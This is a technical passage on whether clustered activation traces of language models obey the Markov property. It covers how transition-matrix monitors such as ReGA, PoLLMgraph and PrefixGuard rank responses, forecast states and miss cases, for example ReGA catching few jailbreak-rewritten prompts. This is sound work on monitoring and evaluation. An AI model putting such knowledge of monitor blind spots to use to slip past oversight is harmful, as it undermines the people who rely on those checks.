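The two repairs that use only labels can recover no more than the memory in the trace. They are still useful when the history gap is large, because splitting clusters of current vectors can't add information those vectors lack. A practical drawback of a hidden Markov model is that its latent state is usually uncertain, so its forecasts start from probabilities over states instead of one known state.

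K-means might split cluster A along a direction unrelated to the next state, which would add a state without recovering any discarded information. A better approach is to use the vector classifier to predict the next state for every vector in A, then separate vectors with different predictions.

Splitting one cluster can also make another violate the lumpability condition. Suppose B contains two kinds of step, one that always leads to A1 and one that always leads to A2. While A is a single cluster, both kinds lead to A, so B satisfies the condition. Once we split A into A1 and A2, B violates it and may need splitting too. The number of transitions to estimate grows quickly. If Chang and colleagues split each of their four categories into six regimes, they would have 24 states and 552 free transition probabilities instead of 12.

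### Grouping histories by the futures they predict

Shalizi and Crutchfield extend splitting by predictions to futures of every length. They put two histories in the same group exactly when each possible future has the same probability after both, and they call these groups causal states. *Software in the natural world* describes the model built from these states as the simplest computational mechanism that can produce the process's behaviour.

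One way to construct causal states is to group histories that have the same probability distribution over the next symbol, then split each group by the distribution over the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. For a clustered trace, the symbols are the cluster labels.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that once we know the causal state, the rest of the past gives no more information about the future. They also prove that the current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, so the sequence of causal states has the Markov property. Finally, they show that any other grouping of histories that predicts as well can only divide the causal states more finely, apart from histories with zero probability, so causal states need the least memory of any equally good predictor.

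These results assume that the process has an unlimited past and that its probabilities don't change over time. Language model responses have a beginning, and their probabilities may drift, so the results apply to them only approximately.

A simple process can have infinitely many causal states. In the original A1/A2/B chain, histories that end in B form one causal state, histories that end in one A form another, histories that end in two As form a third, and so on, because the chance of leaving A falls with each additional A. The underlying chain has only three states, but someone who sees only the labels needs infinitely many causal states to predict perfectly. In practice, a few are enough, because the chance of leaving soon levels off.

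Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise k-means in *How LLMs Learn to Reason*, arguing that its cluster centres lack "an intrinsic dynamical meaning" because the method does not use information about what the model does next. They add that the resulting transition graph changes with the layer, the rule for splitting text, the clustering algorithm and the stage of training.

Some researchers prefer to group histories by the futures they predict, and tested this in a transformer with only 14,000 parameters. Grouping the histories achieved a compression ratio of 78% to 93%, depending on how precisely the researchers rounded the probabilities. Rounding is necessary because two histories almost never give exactly the same probabilities. The researchers consider it infeasible to list these groups directly in a real language model.

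The criticism is right about how k-means works, but k-means clusters can still help with prediction. In the easy condition of the benchmark with known states, X's clusters improved predictions by 0.104 nats, even though the algorithm never used the future. Researchers can measure whether a given set of clusters tracks the language model's dynamics. Hu and colleagues' main analysis doesn't test this, because it uses a simplified model in which reasoning is a walk between 800 abstract concepts, and the walk is Markov by design.

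For large models, a reasonable compromise is to train a classifier to predict the next two or three labels from the current vector, then cluster its predictions instead of the vectors. The number of possible label sequences grows quickly with their length, so the amount of data again limits how far ahead the classifier can predict. The classifier should always predict the original labels. Otherwise, the researcher could improve the score by choosing new labels that are easy to predict but uninformative.

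### Why continuous beliefs need many clusters

Suppose an observer knows the rules of a hidden Markov model but sees only its symbols. The observer's belief state is the probability of each latent state, given the symbols so far. After each new symbol, the observer updates these probabilities:

new belief in state j = Σ belief in state i × P(symbol, j | i) / P(symbol)

The sum runs over all latent states i, and P(symbol) is the probability the observer assigned to that symbol before seeing it. The chances of being in A1 that we calculated earlier, such as 0.5 after one step in A and 0.8 after two, are belief states.

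A belief state gives the probabilities for every future symbol, and together with the next symbol it determines the next belief state. Belief states therefore form a Markov chain, but there may be infinitely many of them. In the A1/A2/B chain, the belief states quickly approach certainty about A1, so a few clusters can represent them well, but in other processes they remain spread out.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three latent states and three symbols. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for these beliefs in the final layer's 64-dimensional vectors, and found a plane in which the vectors formed nearly the same fractal.

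The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it wasn't just a product of the network's design. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also reproduced the pattern on the rest. When the beliefs were randomly reassigned to different inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

Any finite set of clusters must merge infinitely many of these beliefs. Suppose the chance of some next state varies evenly between 0.45 and 0.55 within one cluster. Merging those vectors loses about 0.0017 nats, and halving the cluster's width cuts the loss to about a quarter. If beliefs vary along one dimension, this takes twice as many clusters. But a belief about ten latent states has nine dimensions, and halving the width along all of them takes 2⁹, or 512, times as many.

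If probabilities are restricted to multiples of 0.1, there are 66 possible beliefs about three latent states, 1,001 about five and 92,378 about ten. A real process may visit only a small part of this space, which would reduce the number of clusters needed. But k-means doesn't distinguish the directions that represent beliefs from the others. In the Mess3 experiment, beliefs occupied two of 64 dimensions, so many of the clusters could divide vectors along the other 62.

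There is some evidence that large language models have similar representations. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, with no other information about the processes. Linear formulas recovered the belief states from the language models' activation vectors with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 would be perfect.

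Some of this accuracy probably doesn't depend on tracking the full history. In three of four representative processes, the researchers could recover beliefs calculated from recent letters fairly well even when the input had no memory or only one step of it. For most processes, however, recovery worked better with real sequences than with these artificial ones. In two of the four families of processes, the vectors also contained more information about beliefs than the next-letter probabilities could explain.

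The beliefs seem to affect what the models predict. Moving vectors towards a different belief usually moved the predictions towards those of an observer with that belief, especially in the last third of the layers. Moving the vectors towards a random belief didn't have this effect. But it's unclear whether the part of the belief that doesn't affect the next letter influences later predictions.

The researchers selected processes that the models could predict well, and strings of letters are much simpler than written reasoning. We don't know how many dimensions a model's beliefs have when it solves a mathematics problem. If there are more than a few, a dozen clusters will probably merge many beliefs that lead to different predictions. A hidden Markov model can avoid some of this loss because it uses the probabilities of its latent states, which can vary continuously even when the states are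 few.

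## Which monitoring uses need the Markov property

A transition matrix can be useful for monitoring even if the next state depends on earlier states as well as the current one. Some monitors only count states or rank responses, which doesn't require the Markov property. Others forecast a response's states several steps ahead, and those forecasts can be badly wrong if the property doesn't hold.

| Use | Does it need the Markov property? |
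|---|---|
| Share of steps spent in each state | No |
| Average length of a visit to a state | No |
| Ranking responses, with a threshold set on held-out traces | No, but a wrong model may rank them poorly |
| Reading a score as a probability | Yes, if the score comes from a first-order model |
| Chance of reaching a bad state within n steps | Yes |
| Expected time until an event | Yes, in general |
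| Alarm for unusually long visits | Yes, if the limit comes from the matrix |

### Counting states

State occupancy, the share of steps a trace spends in each state, can be counted directly. In a long trace, the transition matrix gives the same shares because the trace leaves each state as often as it enters it. Aristoff and colleagues sort the quantities that molecular researchers want by the data each requires. With unlimited, correctly weighted data, the ordinary matrix gives exact equilibrium shares for any choice of clusters. Calculating an average travel time requires the trip-based matrix described earlier, and calculating the chance of reaching one state before another requires both matrices.

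The uncertainty of an occupancy estimate depends on memory. In the A1/A2/B chain from the earlier sections, the trace spends 24.2% of its time in B. For a trace of 1,000 steps, the true standard error of that share is about 1.4 percentage points, but the first-order matrix gives only 1.0. Long visits to A are more common than the matrix implies, so the share of time spent in B varies more from one trace to another.

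### Ranking responses with a wrong model

Many detectors score each response and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Suppose a researcher scores 199 normal responses that were not used to fit the scoring model, and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new normal response from the same source then has a 10 in 200 chance, or 5%, of scoring higher. This is true for any scoring rule, even one based on a model that is plainly wrong.

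A detector based on a wrong model may still miss the responses that matter. Suppose normal responses follow the A1/A2/B chain and bad ones follow a true first-order chain with the same transition matrix. A detector that compares first-order likelihoods would then do no better than guessing, even though the bad responses contain fewer very long visits to A. The same detector could work well if the bad responses also had a different transition matrix.

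The score also can't be read as a probability just because the threshold argument holds. Suppose a response starts at even odds of being bad, and one sentence raises those odds to four to one, a probability of 80%. If the splitting rule cuts that sentence into two pieces with the same label, a model that treats the pieces as independent multiplies the odds by four twice and gives 94%. Counting every sentence twice leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but makes the probabilities too extreme.

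### Forecasts and long visits

The A1/A2/B chain shows how a matrix can be right about averages and wrong about forecasts. Here are its first-order predictions next to the true values:

| Quantity | First-order matrix | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a visit to A | 3.125 steps | 3.125 steps |
| Visits to A longer than 10 steps | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| Visits to A longer than 18 steps | 0.10% | 0.90% |
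| Average wait for B from a random moment in A | 3.125 steps | 4.25 steps |
| Chance of reaching B within 5 steps, from a random moment in A | 85% | 74% |

When the chain enters A, it is equally likely to be in A1, which lasts five steps on average, or A2, which lasts 1.25. The average visit is therefore 3.125 steps. But a monitor that checks at a random moment is more likely to catch the chain during a long visit. A1 accounts for 80% of the time spent in A, so the average wait from that moment until the chain leaves A is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 4.25 steps. A first-order model gives 3.125 steps in both cases because its probability of leaving A does not depend on the time already spent there.

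Errors in the tail matter for alarms that detect when a model is stuck. Suppose a researcher wants an alarm to go off in 1% of normal visits to A. The limit calculated from the matrix is 12 steps, but 3.4% of visits last longer than that. Setting the limit from the lengths of past visits instead gives 18 steps and an alarm rate of 0.9%, without assuming anything about memory.

Researchers can often count outcomes directly with language models, because they can collect complete responses. To estimate the chance of reaching a bad state within five steps, they can take every suitable position in their traces and count how many were followed by a bad state within the next five steps. Molecular researchers need a transition matrix more, because they often have to combine many short simulations to describe a process longer than any of them.

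The transition matrix is most appealing when an event is too rare to count directly. On average, fewer than one in 100 visits to state A lasts more than 18 steps, and the matrix underestimates that frequency by a factor of nine. The estimate therefore depends most on the Markov assumption when there is the least data to check it. ProbGuard, a monitor for AI agents, also relies on a transition model, but its states are symbolic predicates rather than activation clusters.

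### How long until a final answer?

Chang and colleagues use a first-order matrix to estimate that a reasoning model needs about 22 more steps to reach a final answer. Their states are categories of text, such as computation and verification, and the expected wait h from category i satisfies

h(i) = 1 + Σ P(i, j) × h(j)

where the sum runs over the three categories other than a final answer. Each wait is one step plus the average wait from wherever that step leads, so there are three equations in three unknowns. The published solutions are 22.5 steps from set-up, 22.0 from computation and 21.3 from verification. Knowing the current category therefore changes the forecast by about one step at most.

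The figure of 22 steps is an average over runs with different models and question sets, and the standard deviation between runs is about 13 steps, so it doesn't describe any particular model very well. As noted in the first section, solving the equations with the averaged matrix gives only 13 to 15 steps. Averaging alone can produce a gap like this. If one run reaches an answer with probability 0.02 at each step and another with probability 0.10, their average waits are 50 and 10 steps, with a mean of 30. The average probability is 0.06, which gives a wait of only about 17 steps. In a single run by Bespoke-Stratos-7B on graduate-level science questions, the wait calculated from the published matrix matches the published wait of about 20 steps.

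Memory creates a second problem. In the second-order table discussed earlier, verification is far more likely to lead to a final answer when the response gave one just before it. The first-order probability averages over both cases, so it is much too high for predicting the first answer.

The second-order table can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Solving similar equations for pairs of categories gives a wait of 20 to 22 steps, compared with 13 to 15 from the first-order matrix. Both calculations use averaged probabilities, so neither is a good estimate for a specific model. But they suggest that ignoring memory makes the wait look too short, and that the published 22 steps may be too low for the same reason. The bias will vary between runs. In the Bespoke-Stratos run, verification led to an answer only 5% of the time overall, which left less room for error in the first-order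 matrix.

The observed responses also support this, at least among failures. Failed responses of at least 100 steps typically first give an answer 28% of the way through, so at least half of them took 28 steps or more to reach one. The average length of all failed responses is 265 steps, and 28% of that is 74 steps. Failed responses may take longer to reach an answer than correct ones, so the overall average could still be 22 steps. Counting the steps before the first answer in every response would check that figure and make the matrix unnecessary for this purpose.

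### PoLLMgraph and hallucinated answers

The next question is whether transitions help detectors that only need to rank responses. *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, PoLLMgraph, which was built to detect false answers. PoLLMgraph reduces each token's activation vector to 1,024 dimensions and sorts the results into 250 cluster states, using either a Gaussian mixture or a grid. Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested it on four models with 13 billion parameters, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 labeled which answers were false.

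The first version of PoLLMgraph fits one transition matrix to false answers and another to factual ones. For a new answer, it uses Bayes' theorem to calculate which matrix more likely produced the trace. The second version fits a hidden Markov model with 100 latent states to the traces. It then finds the most likely latent sequence for each labelled answer and counts how often each latent state occurs in false and factual answers.

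On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the first-order version with mixture clusters had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73, and the hidden Markov version had 0.83 to 0.88. AUC is the same measure as AUROC, and here 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the last token's vector reached 0.64 to 0.67. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, another hallucination benchmark, the first-order version scored 0.62 to 0.68 and the hidden Markov version 0.71 to 0.74.

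It would be natural to conclude that longer memory helps to detect false answers. But when Zhu and colleagues score a new answer with the hidden Markov version, they replace the probability of a latent state given the previous one with its overall frequency in answers of that kind. Their formula then simplifies to

score for kind y = P(y) × Π [ Σ P(latent state | y) × P(cluster state | latent state) ]

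The product is over the tokens, and the inner sum is over the latent states. Each factor depends only on the cluster state of a single token, so reordering the tokens would not change the score. The inner sum is a smoothed estimate of how common that cluster state is in answers of kind y. The more accurate scorer therefore measures occupancy. Transitions affect the score only indirectly, by influencing which cluster states the fitting procedure assigns to the same latent state.

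The amount of data could explain much of the difference in accuracy. Two 250-state transition matrices have 124,500 free probabilities, while the hidden Markov version has 198 that depend on whether an answer is false. That version reached an AUC of 0.85 on one model with 82 labelled answers. Even at 50 tokens each, 82 answers contain only about 4,000 transitions, far too few to estimate both matrices well. With so little data, a first-order scorer could easily do worse than an occupancy scorer even if transitions contained useful information.

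A cleaner test would compare three scorers with the same clusters, labels and amount of smoothing. One would use only the frequencies of the cluster states, another would add first-order transitions, and the third would be a hidden Markov model that kept separate transitions for false and factual answers. Researchers could also shuffle the states within each trace and score it again. If the AUC stayed the same, the order of the states would not be contributing to it.

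### ReGA and harmful prompts

Wei, Wu and Sun (2026), in *ReGA*, come closer to this comparison. ReGA is a filter for harmful prompts and conversations. To build it, they run safe and harmful examples through a language model, take activation vectors from its middle layer, reduce them to eight dimensions and cluster them into 32 states with k-means.

ReGA then sums a state score and a transition score over the last three tokens. A cluster's state score is the share of training inputs ending in it that were safe. The transition score is the probability of moving from one cluster to the next, taken from a matrix fitted only to safe examples. A low total suggests a harmful input. Because ReGA adds the transition probabilities instead of multiplying them, the total isn't the likelihood of a trace under any Markov chain. The total only has to rank inputs, so whether ReGA works doesn't depend on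 the Markov property.

On test examples from the same datasets, ReGA had an average AUROC of 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for conversations across six models. Wei and colleagues also report each part separately:

| Score | Prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| States only | 0.920 | 0.935 |
| Transitions only | 0.865 | 0.880 |
| Both | 0.975 | 0.985 |

Transitions seem to add something here, but the comparison is uneven. The figures for states alone and transitions alone are averages over the tracked states or transitions, whereas the combined score adds them all up. A sum of three noisy state scores could do better than the three do on average, even without transitions. In Alibaba's Qwen, states alone reached 1.000 for prompts, slightly above the 0.998 for states and transitions combined.

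The transition score also contains information about which states an input occupies. In one published example, a request for a script to attack software systems enters a cluster state in which harmful inputs are common and stays there for another token. The matrix gives the move into this state a probability of 0.01 and the repeat a probability of 0.00, to two decimal places. Safe inputs are rarely in that state, so any transition involving it is likely to look unusual.

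That example is one of four that Wei and colleagues work through for the model Vicuna, with five tokens instead of three. An input counts as safe if its total is at least 5.34:

| Prompt | States | Transitions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software systems | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| A harmful request disguised as a game | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Tips for staying healthy | 4.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Singing without drawing attention | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

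The state scores alone separate the two harmful prompts from the two harmless ones. The transition scores don't, because the software request scores higher than the question about singing. None of the four examples shows a need for transitions, though so few examples prove little.

Wei and colleagues also compare ReGA with a small neural network that classifies individual vectors. On HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, ReGA caught 81% and the network caught 56%. They attribute the difference to the fact that the network cannot model transitions. But at the thresholds used, ReGA wrongly flagged about 3% of ordinary chat prompts, compared with 1% for the network. A comparison at the same false alarm rate, with and without the transition score, would be more informative.

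### Choosing among partial responses

Harrasse and colleagues use their latent states to decide which of several partial responses to continue. They first estimate from past responses whether each latent state occurs more often in successful or failed ones. For a new question, the model writes four openings, each up to 25% of the token budget. Their method, PrefixGuard, scores the openings, and the model finishes the best one. The model then generates some additional responses, and PrefixGuard chooses a final answer with a second fixed score.

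The baseline was self-consistency, in which the model writes several complete responses and the most common answer is selected. PrefixGuard was more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and its average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain was 12.5 points, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. The only loss was 2.1 points, for the same model on MMLU-Pro.

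Many of the individual gains are uncertain. Seven of the 11 gains were smaller than the larger of the two methods' standard deviations, and the self-consistency result behind the 12.5-point gain had a standard deviation of 21.7 points. The overall pattern is still fairly convincing, because if the 12 comparisons were independent and each method were equally likely to win, PrefixGuard would win 11 or more only about 0.3% of the time.

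The results provide much less evidence about transitions. The score for an opening combines four signals: a measure of reasoning quality from the compressed vectors, the estimated value of its transitions, the likelihood of those transitions, and an occupancy penalty based only on time spent in states associated with failure. Harrasse and colleagues do not report results for a version without the two transition signals, so the occupancy penalty, the quality measure or the final selection step could account for most of the gain.

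PrefixGuard only has to rank openings of responses to the same question, so it could work even if the latent states depended on more of their history than the Markov checks detected. If it instead stopped any response whose estimated chance of failure exceeded 90%, that estimate would have to be accurate, and the undetected dependence could make it wrong.

### Checking forecasts before relying on them

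Anyone forecasting from a transition matrix should compare its predictions with held-out traces at the horizon the monitor will use. It helps to group the comparisons by something the matrix ignores, such as how long the current visit has lasted. In the A1/A2/B chain, the matrix gives an 85% chance of reaching B within five steps, however long the chain has been in A. The true chance is 84% when the chain has just entered A but 68% after four steps there, so testing only new visits would make the forecast look excellent.

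Forecasts also need error bars, which researchers can get by resampling whole traces, as described earlier, and recalculating the forecast each time. But error bars don't correct a wrong model. With more data from the A1/A2/B chain, they would narrow around a predicted wait for B of 3.125 steps, even though the true wait from a random moment in A is 4.25 steps.

### When the model or the prompts change

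Held-out traces only justify a threshold for responses of the same kind. At its more sensitive threshold, ReGA caught an average of 87% of harmful inputs from four datasets it hadn't trained on. It caught only 35% of harmful requests that attackers had rewritten to get past a model's safeguards, and 14% of those from WildJailbreak, a particularly varied collection. The false alarm rate on normal prompts could stay at 3% throughout, so monitoring false alarms alone would not reveal the missed attacks.

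If a change in the system prompt raises every score by the same amount, the researcher only needs to reset the threshold using normal responses collected under the new prompt. Lower false alarm rates require more of these responses, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 by the ranking argument above.

Changing the threshold doesn't help when a scorer's ranking has become less accurate. When Zhu and colleagues trained the hidden Markov version of PoLLMgraph on only a quarter of TruthfulQA's categories, its AUC was 0.71 to 0.74, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 when the training data covered all of them. Training on HaluEval and testing on TruthfulQA had a similar effect. With mixture clusters, the hidden Markov version's lead over the first-order version shrank from more than 0.1 to about 0.03 on both models tested, though with grid clusters it remained at 0.10 or more. The occupancy scorer had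 probably learned some patterns specific to the topics or style of its training questions, so it needs to be refitted on new labelled examples.

Forecasts can change with the prompt too. In the Bespoke-Stratos run described above, the estimated wait for an answer was about 20 steps with the basic prompt and 23 to 24 when the prompt asked for several independent lines of reasoning. After switching to a different language model, the researcher has to repeat the clustering as well as the fit, because the new model's activation vectors have no fixed relation to the old cluster centres.

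### Using ranges instead of exact probabilities

Another approach is to treat the transition probabilities as uncertain. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, do this with interval hidden Markov models, which give each transition a range of possible probabilities. They designed the method for systems such as an autonomous plane deciding whether traffic on the runway makes it unsafe to land. Their monitor considers every hidden Markov model within these ranges and reports the highest risk that any of them gives.

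Suppose a monitor uses a model in which A has two latent states, A1 and A2, and a visit is equally likely to start in either. The model gives only ranges for the chance of leaving for B, 0.15 to 0.25 from A1 and 0.7 to 0.9 from A2. After two steps in A, the chance that B comes next is between 0.23 and 0.38, so the monitor reports the upper bound, 0.38. With the exact probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, it would report 0.32.

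The risk is highest when the chance of reaching B is 0.25 in A1 and 0.7 in A2. If the chance in A2 were 0.9, the risk would be lower, because a visit that had already lasted two steps would almost certainly be in A1. The monitor therefore can't find the highest risk by setting every probability of reaching B as high as possible, and has to search over whole models. Skurka and colleagues show that the time this search takes grows only polynomially with the length of the observed sequence.

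Skurka and colleagues also prove that the monitor never reports a lower risk than the best possible monitor would, provided that the real system is a hidden Markov model within the ranges. They assume that they know the system's states and which transitions are possible, for example from the laws of physics, and they learn the ranges from simulations in which they can see the states. The condition is hard to meet for a language model because nobody has a list of the states in its reasoning.

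Ranges also don't help much if the states are wrong. With enough data from the A1/A2/B chain, a first-order model of A and B might put the chance of leaving A between 0.31 and 0.33. A monitor using that range would never report more than 0.33, although the true chance is 0.5 at the start of every visit. To include the true chance at every step, the range would have to run from 0.2 to 0.5. The chance of reaching B within five steps would then be anywhere between 67% and 97%, which is too wide a range to be very useful. Splitting A into two states, where the activation vectors allow it, would give much narrower forecasts.
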